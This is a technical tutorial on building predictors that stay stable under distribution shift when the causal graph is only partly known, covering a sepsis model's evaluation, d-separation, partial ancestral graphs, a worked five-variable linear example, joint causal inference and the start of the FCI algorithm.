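# Building predictors that stay valid under distribution shift when the causal graph is only partly known

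## What a stable predictor is and what a partial causal graph tells us

A predictive model learns a relationship between features and an outcome from training data produced in source environments, and people then use it in a target environment where conditions differ. This difference is called distribution shift. A stable predictor relies on a relationship that is the same in all of these environments. To work out in advance which relationships will hold after a given change, researchers use causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. However, they rarely know the whole graph, and data usually narrow it down only to a set of candidate graphs.

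### A sepsis model that followed its clinicians

The Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used in US hospitals, scores inpatients every 20 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not, so that 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. With every score up to discharge included, the AUROC was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. And with only the scores from before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids, it was 0.47. Much of what looked like foresight seems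 to have come from the clinicians, whose suspicions had already left traces in the record. (Earlier scores also rest on less data, so the traces need not account for the entire fall.)

Such traces carry a lot of information. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm had higher rates, 93.0% if the count was low and 91.4% if it was high. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient. For 174 of the tests, the result or the timing improved on survival predictions from age, sex and race. For 118 of those, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

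The hour of a blood test does not itself affect a patient's health. Neither study involved a change of hospital, but the association would disappear at a hospital that practised the same medicine and drew everyone's blood before the morning round. A model trained in Boston would still raise the risk score of anyone there with a 4 am test.

### Mechanisms and mechanism shifts

Predicting which associations a change will break takes a description of how the data came about. The usual one is the structural causal model. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, build it from background variables that stand for everything outside the model, a set of variables for the model to explain, one function for each of these, and a probability distribution over the background variables. A toy version of the blood-test case needs three functions:

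- severity of illness: k = f₁(u₁)
- hour of the test: t = f₂(k, u₂)
- death: y = f₃(k, u₃)

Each function and its noise term u form a mechanism, the process that generates one variable from its direct causes. Leaving a variable out of an equation is also a causal assumption. For example, omitting the hour t from f₃ means assuming that moving a test from 4 pm to 4 am, with severity fixed, would not change anyone's chance of dying.

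If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(k, t, y) = P(k) · P(t | k) · P(y | k)

A mechanism shift changes one of these factors between environments and leaves the others alone. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) allows the factor to change arbitrarily, so a guarantee has to hold however large the change is. The variables whose mechanisms change form the shift set (some papers call them mutable variables). In the toy model, the shift set contains only the hour of the test. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives a more realistic example, P(test order | age, patient history). Clinicians can change their ordering habits while the patient population stays the same.

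Some invented numbers show the damage. Let 20% of patients be severely ill, and let 30% of these die, against 2% of the rest. In the source hospital, doctors test 60% of the severely ill at night and 10% of the rest. It follows that 60% of the patients with a night test are severely ill, and

P(death | night) = 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 18.8%.

The target hospital tests 80% of all its patients at night, whatever their condition. Only 20% of the patients with a night test are severely ill, so the same calculation gives a death rate of 7.6% for patients with a night test. The rate differs because the mix of patients who get a night test has changed. The mechanism for death is the same, and among the severely ill, the death rate after a night test is 30% in both hospitals.

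### Reading independences off a graph

A causal graph shows only which variables enter which function in the equations. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, so the toy model becomes T ← K → Y, where T is the hour, K is severity and Y is the outcome, death. A variable's direct causes are its parents. Its ancestors are all the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to it, and it is a descendant of each of them. If no chain of arrows returns to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

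Common causes often go unrecorded. Most hospital databases, for example, have no column for severity. We then remove K from the graph and join its two effects with a bidirected edge, T ↔ Y, which represents a hidden common cause. Two variables can have both a directed and a bidirected edge between them, because X may cause Y while something unmeasured also influences both.

We use d-separation to work out what the graph implies about the data. Given two variables, we choose a set Z of other variables to condition on, meaning that we hold their values fixed. We then trace every path between the two variables, following edges in either direction, and check whether Z blocks it. Whether a path is blocked depends on three patterns that its edges can form.

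- **Chain**, A → B → C. The path is open, and conditioning on B blocks it. If lung cancer leads to chest pain and chest pain leads to painkiller purchases, then among people with equal pain the purchases carry no further news about cancer.
- **Fork**, A ← B → C. Again the path is open and conditioning on B blocks it. Severity makes night tests and deaths go together. Among equally ill patients they no longer do.
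- **Collider**, A → B ← C. Here everything is the other way round. The path is closed to begin with, and conditioning on B, or on any descendant of B, opens it. Pearl and Bareinboim use two independent coins as an illustration. Once a witness testifies that at least one of them shows tails, the coins are no longer independent: heads on one now guarantees tails on the other.

One blocking point is enough to block a path. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution the graph can generate.

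### The environment as a node

An extra node, E, represents the environment in the graph and has an arrow into each variable in the shift set. Pearl and Bareinboim call a graph with such nodes a selection diagram. (They use a separate node for each shifted mechanism, but one node with several arrows is enough here.) They draw an arrow wherever a function or its noise distribution *might* differ between the populations, so the strong assumptions are the missing arrows, each of which means that a mechanism is the same everywhere. The diagram also assumes that all environments share one underlying graph and differ only in known places. *External Validity* acknowledges that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one population, and *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) still describes it as the standard setting.

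The new node has no probability distribution, so Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) draw it as a square in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. It is a label, for example 1 for records from before the COVID-19 pandemic and 2 for records from after it, and the argument does not depend on how likely either label is.

With E in place, it takes only a line to get from the graph to a guarantee. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, call a distribution P(Y | Z) stable for a set of environments if it is the same in any two of them. A stable predictor is a model of such a distribution. Now suppose that Z d-separates Y from E. Then Y is independent of E given Z, or in symbols

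P(Y | Z, E = e) = P(Y | Z, E = e′) for all environments e and e′,

and this is just the definition of stability. A set of features with this property is a separating set. (Work on carrying causal effects from one population to another has a close cousin of the idea, which *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) and others call an s-admissible set.) The argument uses no data from the target environment and puts no limit on the size of the shift. It does leave a practical condition in place: no model can learn P(Y | Z) at values of Z that never occur in the source data.

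With its environment node, the toy model is E → T ← K → Y. Conditioning on the hour alone opens the collider at T and connects E to Y through K, which explains the jump from 18.8% to 7.6%. Conditioning on severity as well blocks the path at K, so the risk stays constant at 30%. Conditioning on nothing also keeps the path blocked, because the collider stays closed, and the overall death rate is 7.6% in both hospitals. But a model that conditions on nothing gives every patient the same risk, so a separating set can yield a predictor that is stable but nearly useless.

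Sometimes the only separating set is the empty one. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer (Y) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Lung cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking (K), which nobody recorded, raises the risk of lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. The prescribing policy differs between hospitals, so E points at A. Conditioning on aspirin use opens the path E → A ← K → Y, and so does conditioning on chest pain, because chest pain is a descendant of aspirin use. The model therefore cannot safely use either variable. If the hospitals had recorded smoking, the model could have safely conditioned on all three variables, because smoking blocks the path through K and aspirin use blocks the remaining one, E →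 A → C ← Y.

If E has a direct edge to Y, no set of variables separates them, not even the empty set, because there is no variable between them on that path to condition on.

### Why data leave the graph open

So far we have assumed that the graph is known. Part of the graph can be learned from data, but this requires an additional assumption called faithfulness, which means that every conditional independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. The assumption is needed because d-separation guarantees independence, but an open path does not guarantee dependence. For example, suppose M = 2X + u and Y = 3M − 6X + v, where u and v are independent noise. X affects Y both directly and through M, but substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3u + v. The two effects cancel, so X and Y are independent even though the paths between them are open.

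Even if we assume faithfulness and have unlimited data, several graphs may fit the data equally well. The simplest example is X → Y and X ← Y. Neither graph implies any independence, and any joint distribution factors both as P(x) · P(y | x) and as P(y) · P(x | y). A graph with a hidden common cause, X ↔ Y, fits just as well.

For prediction under shift the difference is anything but academic. Let the mechanism of X change between environments:

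- In E → X → Y, conditioning on X blocks the path, and P(Y | X) is stable.
- In E → X ← Y, X is a collider, and P(Y | X) is unstable.
- With E → X ↔ Y, X is again a collider, and P(Y | X) is unstable for the same reason.

We cannot tell which of these situations we are in from data on X and Y in one environment. Data from several environments help somewhat, because Y varies with E in the first graph but not in the other two. Methods that learn graphs from pooled data use this difference.

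A Markov equivalence class consists of all the graphs that imply the same conditional independences among the measured variables. *Markov equivalence for ancestral graphs* (2009) restates the result that two DAGs are equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a pattern A → B ← C with no edge between A and C. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C belong to one class because the only independence each implies is that A and C are independent given B. The graph A → B ← C implies instead that A and C are independent without conditioning on B, and it is the only member of its class.

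The graph used to represent the class depends on whether hidden common causes are possible. If there are none, it is a completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG. An arrow in a CPDAG means that every DAG in the class has that arrow, and an undirected edge means that the class contains at least one DAG with the edge pointing in each direction (Maathuis and Colombo, 2013, *A generalized back-door criterion*).

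It is hard to justify assuming that hospital data have no hidden common causes, as the example of unrecorded smoking showed. Without that assumption, infinitely many graphs over measured and unmeasured variables can produce the same relations among the measured ones. Researchers first collapse these graphs into a maximal ancestral graph (MAG), which has at most one edge between any two measured variables and preserves their independences and ancestral relations. Different MAGs can still imply the same independences, so a partial ancestral graph (PAG) represents a whole class of equivalent MAGs in a single graph.

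### Reading a partial ancestral graph

Each end of an edge in a PAG carries a tail, an arrowhead or a circle. On an edge between A and B, a tail at A means that A is a cause of B, directly or through other variables, in every member of the class. An arrowhead at A means that A is not a cause of B in any member. A circle means that the end is a tail in at least one MAG in the class and an arrowhead in at least one other. Some older definitions also allowed circles at ends where all members agree, but *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) uses them only where members differ, which is more informative.

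| Edge | What holds in every member of the class |
|---|---|
| A → B | A is a cause of B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other; they have a hidden common cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, or a hidden common cause may link them, or both |
| A o–o B | A and B are adjacent; the direction is open at both ends |

A small case shows how the marks arise. Take four measured variables: the calibration of a hospital's blood analyser (A), a patient's kidney function according to a scan (B), the analyser's creatinine reading (X), and the drug dose that a pharmacist sets from the reading (Y, the outcome). Suppose the data show that A and B are independent, that A and B together are independent of Y given X, and nothing beyond what these two facts imply. The PAG is

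A o→ X ←o B, with X → Y.

Calibration and kidney function are independent, but they become dependent when we condition on the reading, X. This happens only if X is a collider, so both edges have arrowheads at X. The circles at A and B remain because a hidden common cause of A and X would produce the same independences as an arrow from A to X, and likewise for B.

In the data, conditioning on X separates A and Y. If the edge between X and Y had an arrowhead at X, X would be a collider between A and Y, and conditioning on it would connect them instead. The mark at X is therefore a tail, which means X is a cause of Y. Since Y cannot also be a cause of X, the mark at Y is an arrowhead.

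Circles leave some causal relations undetermined. A path from one variable to another is possibly directed if no arrowhead on it points back towards the start, and the first variable is then a possible ancestor of the second. The path A o→ X → Y is possibly directed, so calibration (A) is a possible ancestor of the dose (Y): it influences the dose in some members of the class but not in others. The reading (X) is an ancestor of the dose in every member. A is not a possible ancestor of B, because the arrowhead at X on the edge from B points back towards A.

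The last item is easy to miss. An arrow in a PAG establishes that one variable causes another, but a hidden common cause may still link the same two variables. Subbaswamy and Saria give the simplest example: a graph with only X → Y and a graph with both X → Y and X ↔ Y collapse into the same MAG. An arrow is a *visible edge* if the graph excludes the hidden common cause. Maathuis and Colombo give the condition, which goes back to earlier work by Zhang. The edge X → Y is visible if there is some variable C, not adjacent to Y, that satisfies either of the following:

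- C has an edge with an arrowhead at X.
- C connects to X by a path that ends in an arrowhead at X, on which every variable in between is both a collider and a parent of Y.

In the dosing example, the calibration A serves as C because it has an edge into X and none to Y. If a hidden cause influenced both the reading X and the dose Y, conditioning on X would open a path from A through X and the hidden cause to Y, making A and Y dependent given X. They are independent given X, so there is no such hidden cause. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) proves that an arrow in a MAG is visible exactly when no graph that the MAG represents has a bidirected edge alongside it, even when the way units enter the sample is biased. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) shows that a visible edge still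 excludes a hidden common cause when the system has feedback loops.

Whether the edge X → Y is visible matters for stability. Suppose the hospital changes its reagent, which shifts the mechanism that generates the creatinine reading X. Every graph in the class then contains E → X → Y with no hidden common cause of X and Y, so X separates E from Y in all of them and P(Y | X) is stable, however the circles at A and B are resolved. If A and B were not in the data, the PAG would be X o–o Y, and the same change would leave P(Y | X) stable in some members of the class and unstable in others.

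## Stating the shift: what must be assumed and what data can supply

The dosing example specified its shift. In practice, someone has to specify which mechanisms will change, because the training data do not contain that information.

### Why source data cannot settle the matter

Suppose P(Y | Z) is the same in fifty source hospitals, and the model will be used in a fifty-first that may have adopted a new definition of sepsis. P(Y | Z) is different there if the definition has changed, and may well be the same otherwise. The source data would be the same either way, so no analysis of them can show whether the definition has changed. Data from more patients at the source hospitals would only make the estimate of P(Y | Z) in those hospitals more precise.

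Researchers who otherwise disagree about methods accept that source data alone cannot establish what will hold in the target. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, state that no amount of source data can determine whether a feature set is stable from source to target. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust (2026) cites older results in learning theory for the claim that, without information relating the two environments, no rule learned in the source controls the error in the target.

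### What each kind of data adds

We must make an assumption about whatever the data don't show about the shift, so how much we must assume depends on the data we have. The table distinguishes four situations. Data are labelled if they include the outcome.

| Data at hand | What the data can show | What remains to be assumed |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled source | A partial graph | The whole shift set |
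| Several labelled sources | Also, which relationships differ among the sources | That the target brings no harmful shift of a new kind |
| Labelled sources and unlabelled target inputs | Also, how the features have changed in the target | That the mechanism of Y has not changed |
| Labelled sources and a few labelled target cases | Also, roughly how well each predictor does in the target | Little about the shift, but a small sample leaves a lot of noise |

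With a single source, Subbaswamy and Saria point out, one can still learn a PAG, but it contains no environment variable. The shift set then has to come from prior knowledge alone. (They add that this is how people usually place environment nodes anyway.)

With data from several sources, we can look for mechanisms that differ between them, but a mechanism that happens to be the same in every source looks just like one that never changes. Subbaswamy and Saria give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, trained on data from hospitals that use different equipment but follow the same imaging protocols. A relationship that holds across these hospitals withstands a change of equipment. It may still break at a hospital with a different mix of front-to-back and back-to-front images, and the model's developers would have no warning of this from the training data.

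Unlabelled target inputs are often easy to get, since a new hospital can share its patients' measurements long before anyone knows who died. They show how the features are distributed, but we need labelled target cases to see P(Y | Z). Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) note in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that once we have labelled cases, we can test stability into the target instead of assuming it. If we had infinitely many, no method could beat training on the target alone, but with only a handful, we have to choose among candidate predictors.

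### A five-variable example

Kostin and colleagues work through a linear example in which the right choice depends on the size of the shift. They have skin cancer in mind, with two risk factors, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

- X₁ = U₁ + m₁ and X₂ = U₂ + m₂
- Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
- X₃ = Y + U₃ + m₃ and X₄ = Y + U₄ + m₄

The U terms are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The m terms are constants that can differ between environments. They are all 0 in the source. In the target, m₁, m₂ and m₃ equal t and m₄ stays 0, so the shift set is {X₁, X₂, X₃}. We fit linear predictors in the source, with unlimited data, and apply them unchanged in the target.

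The best prediction from X₁ and X₂ is X₁ + X₂. It differs from Y by U_Y, so the expected squared error is 1. The equation for Y is the same in the target, and so is the error.

When we predict Y from X₁, X₂ and X₄, the only unknown part of Y is U_Y, because X₁ and X₂ determine the rest. The difference X₄ − X₁ − X₂ equals U_Y + U₄. Since U_Y and U₄ have equal variance, the best linear estimate of U_Y is half this difference. The remaining error is (U_Y − U₄)/2, with variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. None of this involves t, so the error variance is also 1/2 in the target.

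**Using everything.** X₃ provides a second reading, X₃ − X₁ − X₂ = U_Y + U₃. The best estimate of U_Y is now a third of the sum of the two readings, which leaves an error of (U_Y − U₃ − U₄)/3, with variance 3/9 = 1/3. But in the target, the reading from X₃ is too high by t, so the prediction is too high by t/3 and the squared error grows to 1/3 + t²/9.

| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
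|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.11 |

The shifts in X₁ and X₂ add no error because Y moves with them, so all the added error comes from the shift in X₃. The predictor with all four features and the one without X₃ are equally good when 1/3 + t²/9 = 1/2, which gives t = √1.5, or about 1.22. This shift is not large, since X₃ has a standard deviation of 2 in the source and the shift is about 0.6 of that. The predictor that uses only the causes beats the full one when the shift exceeds √6, or about 2.45.

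*Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) calls the loss from relying on a relationship that has changed "transfer bias" and the loss from leaving out useful features "incomplete information bias". The lowest possible error in the target is 1/3. The full predictor exceeds this by t²/9, all from transfer bias, and the predictor without X₃ exceeds it by 1/6, all from incomplete information.

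Without knowing t, we cannot say which predictor will have the larger error. Leaving out X₃ raises the error by at most 1/6 over using all four features, but including it can raise the error by any amount, depending on t. If we can put probabilities on t, the full predictor has an average error of 1/3 plus one ninth of the average of t², so leaving out X₃ is better whenever the average of t² exceeds 1.5. A 5% chance of t = 6, with no shift otherwise, is enough (0.05 × 36 = 1.8). A developer with good reason to believe that t will stay below 1 should use all four features.

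Two more general results support the same conclusion. Kostin and colleagues study linear models without hidden common causes, in which shifts add a term to the affected variables. For almost all parameter values, a separating set has the same error in the target as in the source, while the error of any other set grows in proportion to t². Rojas-Carulla and colleagues let the effect of Y on a feature vary randomly around zero across environments. A regression that ignores this feature does at least as well, on average over targets, as one that uses it. If the effect varies around a nonzero value, this is guaranteed only if the variation is large enough.

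### Three assumptions that close the gap

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that if P(Y | Z) is the same in all sources, it is also the same in the target. They note that we can test whether it is the same in all sources, but not whether this extends to the target. They believe that no interesting guarantee is possible without some assumption of this type. Theirs is weaker than the traditional *covariate shift* assumption, which requires the distribution of Y given *all* features to stay the same.

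They prove that if Z really is stable, predicting the mean of Y given Z has the lowest worst-case squared error over all targets that share P(Y | Z). This is because for any such target, there is another in which Z and Y have the same joint distribution but the other features are pure noise. No predictor can beat the Z-based one on this second target, and the Z-based predictor has the same error on both. Any other predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least as high.

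The theorem takes Z as given. To find it, their algorithm tests every feature set for stability across the sources and, among the sets that pass, picks the one with the lowest validation error. They acknowledge that when several sets pass and only some are stable in the target, the data cannot say which. The five-variable example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are two sources, which differ only in m₁. All eight sets that contain X₁ pass the test, including the full set. It predicts best, so the algorithm picks it, and its error in the target grows with t². (ICP intersects the sets that pass and keeps only X₁, which is not stable in the target either.)

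Suppose every mechanism that shifts in the target also shifted among the sources. Under faithfulness, any feature set that passed the invariance test would then separate Y from all the shifts that matter, so it would stay valid in the target. Having many sources does not make up for mechanisms that never varied among them. With a hundred identical sources, every feature set would pass.

Magliacane and colleagues assume instead that the target shift does not act directly on Y, so the graph has no arrow from the environment node to Y. (They also assume faithfulness, and that any conditional independence involving Y in the sources still holds in the target.) They call the assumption strong but doubt the problem can be solved without something like it.

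A variant of the five-variable example bears them out. Let m₁ and m₂ equal t as before, but now leave X₃'s equation alone, add t to the equation for Y, and set m₄ to −t. Working through the equations gives

X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y + U₃ + t and X₄ = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y + U₄,

exactly as in the original target. The features have the same joint distribution in both versions, so even unlimited unlabelled target inputs cannot distinguish them. But Y is now higher by t, and the predictor based on X₁, X₂ and X₄, which was safe before, has an error of 1/2 + t².

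If we can rule out a direct effect on Y, we can tell from the same unlabelled inputs which variable has shifted. Given the graph and the additive form of the shifts, X₃ has shifted because the average of X₃ − X₁ − X₂ has risen to t, and X₄ has not because the average of X₄ − X₁ − X₂ is still 0. We could then subtract t from X₃ to bring the error back down to 1/3.

The assumption is more believable in some fields than in others. Magliacane and colleagues give the example of single-gene knockout experiments. As far as biologists know, knocking out a gene directly affects only that gene's expression, so the assumption is reasonable for predicting the expression of any other gene. It is harder to justify in hospitals, where a new treatment that nobody records has a direct effect on mortality in the graph. If the records include the treatment, its effect runs through a measured variable and is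 no longer direct. Measuring more variables therefore makes the assumption easier to satisfy.

Data can sometimes confirm that the environment has no direct effect on Y. Suppose D is a descendant of Y and is independent of the environment given some set S that contains neither Y nor any of Y's descendants. If the environment had a direct effect on Y, the effect would pass through Y to D, and nothing in S could block it.

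Subbaswamy and Saria ask the user to declare the shift set, and their guarantee covers arbitrary changes in the declared mechanisms only. In the five-variable example, with the graph known, declaring X₁, X₂ and X₃ leads to the predictor with error 1/2. Adding X₄ as a precaution leaves only the two causes as predictors and raises the error to 1. If the user forgets X₃, the method returns the full predictor, and the guarantee does not cover the shift that actually occurs.

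They tried this on 24,787 intensive care patients from three hospitals, with death as the outcome. The graph they learned from the pooled data marked 12 variables as possibly shifting between hospitals. They declared only two: the type of admission and the time of day of lab tests. A change in a physiological variable such as bicarbonate, they argued, might reflect a real difference in treatment, and predictions ought to respond to that. They trained models at Hospital 1 and tested them at all three. These are the median AUROCs:

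| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no protection | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against the 2 declared shifts | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Protected against all 12 possible shifts | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Protecting against every shift reduced predictive performance considerably, and protecting against two shifts brought only a small gain at the new hospitals. The test also favored the method. Subbaswamy and Saria simulated the lab times so that they correlated with death in opposite directions at Hospitals 1 and 3, and they used data from all three hospitals to learn the graph.

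Declaring a shift set that leaves out Y implies the assumption of Magliacane and colleagues but is much stronger, because it also requires every other undeclared mechanism to stay fixed. The advantage of a list is that people can challenge it, as when a laboratory manager objects that the analysers are being replaced next month. It is much harder to challenge the claim that whatever held in five hospitals will hold in a sixth. Declaring the shift seems the better option when someone knows what is about to change; otherwise, the method has to rely more on varied sources or target inputs.

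### What robustness to every shift would require

A theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, might seem to rule out getting by on so little. They prove that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. An agent here is anything that observes some variables and makes a decision with some utility. A classifier qualifies: its decision is the predicted label, and its utility is the loss with the sign reversed. The theorem has these conditions:

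- Each variable has finitely many values, and the variables together include all common causes. The agent need not observe all of them.
- The decision does not influence anything that in turn influences the utility. Prediction tasks meet this condition.
- The best policy depends on the environment: at least two distributions compatible with the model have different optimal policies.
- The agent has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention replaces the value v of a variable with f(v), where f ignores all other variables. It might fix the value, add a constant or flip a yes to a no. A mixture picks among such interventions at random, with set probabilities.

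The agent may know which shift has occurred and use a different policy for each. Under these conditions, its policies are enough to identify the causal graph and the joint distribution of all ancestors of the utility. This holds for all models except a set of measure zero in the space of parameters. One exception is a model in which some variable changes the variance of the utility but not its mean, since no optimal decision depends on that variable.

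The proof recovers the model's parameters from the points where the optimal decision switches as the mixtures vary. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives a more intuitive argument. To keep control of the utility under every disturbance, the agent has to know how the utility's direct causes affect it, how their own causes affect them, and so on upstream.

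If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the optimum, its policies still determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's parameters grow linearly with δ, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find optimal policies. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment.

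A stable predictor has to meet much weaker requirements than the agent in the theorem. The theorem concerns shifts in every variable, including Y and any hidden variables, while a declared shift set may contain only two or three features. The agent must also be close to the best possible in each environment, but a stable predictor only needs its error to stay the same. The predictor based on X₁, X₂ and X₄ therefore counts as a success, even though it is 1/6 worse than the best possible in the target for every t.

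To build a stable predictor, we need to know only one separation in the graph. The two causes X₁ and X₂ separate Y from shifts in all four features, and they would still do so if X₃ affected X₄ or X₄ affected X₃. The strengths of the effects do not matter either. In the dosing example, P(Y | X) was stable even though the PAG left open whether the analyser's calibration affects the reading. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts need only part of the causal model, but they leave the details to future work.

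Even so, their theorem sets a limit that matters when the graph is only partly known. Suppose the only feature, X, is an effect of Y. A method guaranteed to predict near-optimally under shifts in both variables must identify that the arrow runs from Y to X. Data from one environment cannot settle that direction without further assumptions, so no choice of architecture or training procedure can provide the guarantee by itself. Even unlabelled data from a shifted environment can help, because a change in the mechanism of Y generally alters the distribution of X if Y causes X, but not if X causes Y.

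## Learning a partial graph from data pooled across contexts

Subbaswamy and Saria found 12 possibly shifting variables in a graph learned from patient records pooled across three hospitals. Each row of such a table must also include the hospital it came from, which can determine the direction of edges that the rest of the data leave undirected.

Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2020), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, turn this idea into a procedure, joint causal inference (JCI):

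1. Add context variables to each dataset, such as the hospital, the year or the laboratory reagent.
2. Stack the datasets into one table.
3. Where some context variables determine another, merge them or leave out some of the contexts.
4. Run a causal discovery algorithm, which learns a graph from data, on the whole table, and tell it what you know about how the context variables relate to the other columns.

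The other columns are the system variables. A randomized trial is the smallest case, with one context variable (drug or placebo) and one system variable (the patient's health). If the two columns are dependent, the drug affects health. An algorithm that searches each arm of the trial separately for independences and then combines the results learns nothing here, because each arm contains only one variable and all the information is in the difference between the arms.

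### How a context orients an edge

In the earlier example of the creatinine reading (X) and the drug dose (Y), let a context variable C record whether the laboratory was using its old or its new reagent. Suppose the new reagent adds 10 units to every reading, and the pharmacist gives 2 mg less for every extra 10 units. Average doses fall by 2 mg after the change, so C and Y are dependent. But patients with the same reading, such as 120, get the same dose under either reagent, so C and Y are independent given X.

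Since X separates C from Y, no edge joins C and Y. The edge between C and X has an arrowhead at X, because patients' readings did not cause the laboratory to change its reagent. By the same argument as for the analyser's calibration (A) earlier, X cannot be a collider between C and Y, so X causes Y and the two have no hidden common cause.

In 1997, Gregory Cooper built an algorithm on this pattern called local causal discovery (LCD). In the earlier version of the dosing example, we needed two features, A and B, to orient the same edge, because we had to learn from the data that their edges point into X. Here C alone is enough, because we know in advance that its edge points into X. We don't need to know whether C causes X or only shares a hidden cause with it, since the edge has an arrowhead at X in both cases.

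The pattern appears in only one of the four ways in which X and Y might be related when the context acts on X alone:

| True relation | C and Y | C and Y given X | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Dependent | Independent | X causes Y, with no hidden common cause |
| Y → X | Independent | Dependent | X does not cause Y |
| X ↔ Y | Independent | Dependent | X does not cause Y |
| X → Y and X ↔ Y | Dependent | Dependent | Nothing about X and Y |

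### What JCI assumes about the contexts

JCI always assumes that a single structural causal model generates the contexts and the system together. Three further assumptions are optional.

The first is that no system variable causes a context variable. This is safe if the context is a patient's age, or if someone fixed the context before taking any measurements. It can fail when patients choose their hospital. Suppose lung cancer (Y) causes chest pain (X), and people with chest pain go to a specialist hospital (C). In the graph Y → X → C, X separates C from Y, as it did in the reagent example. An algorithm that assumes chest pain can't affect the choice of hospital will conclude that chest pain causes cancer. This error is harmless if the hospitals differ only in who goes there, because P(Y | X) is then the same in both. But if the target hospital hands out more painkillers, the mechanism that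 produces chest pain changes, and so does P(Y | X), although the learned graph implies that P(Y | X) is stable.

The second assumption is that context and system variables have no hidden common cause. Patients' choices can violate this one too, because people often go to the nearest hospital, and their neighborhood also affects their health. Even randomization does not always ensure that it holds. Mooij and colleagues imagine a researcher who flips a coin to decide which plants get a daily dose of sugar dissolved in water, while the others get nothing. The coin also determines which plants get water. If the table has a column for sugar but none for water, a researcher who uses JCI with the first two assumptions will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. The placebo effect causes the same problem in a trial that is not blinded.

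The third assumption treats the relations among the context variables as generic, so the algorithm joins every pair with a bidirected edge and learns nothing more about how they are related. Mooij and colleagues prove that this does not distort the rest of the graph if the first two assumptions hold and no two context variables are independent, conditionally or otherwise. A common design, with one baseline context and a single change switched on in each of the others, meets this condition automatically. No two changes are ever on together, so they are all dependent. The condition fails if two reagents and two dosing protocols occur in all four combinations with equal numbers of patients, since reagent and protocol are then independent. The analyst can check this condition directly from the context columns, unlike the other two assumptions.

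This form of JCI also assumes no selection bias, an assumption that hospital records can violate. If severe illness and living alone both make admission more likely, they will be dependent among inpatients even if neither affects the other.

Faithfulness now has to hold for the pooled table, but not within each context. Suppose one hospital gives everyone the same dose, whatever the reading. X and Y are then independent within that hospital, which would suggest no edge between them. In the pooled table they are still dependent given the hospital, so the edge stays.

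### FCI step by step

Fast causal inference (FCI) is the standard algorithm for learning a PAG. We can illustrate it by adding two variables to the reagent example, kidney function according to a scan (B) and the level of the drug in the patient's blood a day later (W). Suppose the true graph has the edges C → X, B → X, X → Y, Y → W and B → W. The edge B → W reflects that weak kidneys clear the drug slowly.

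FCI starts by joining all ten pairs of variables. It then removes the edge between two variables whenever it finds a set that makes them independent, and remembers the set:

| Edge removed | Separating set |
|---|---|
| C – B | None needed |
| C – Y | X |
| B – Y | X |
| C – W | B and Y |
| X – W | B and Y |

Next, FCI finds unshielded colliders. It checks each variable that is adjacent to two others that are not adjacent to each other. If the middle variable is not in the set that separated the outer two, it must be a collider, so both edges get an arrowhead at that variable. C and B are independent without conditioning on X, so X is a collider between them. B and Y are independent given X alone, so W is a collider between them.

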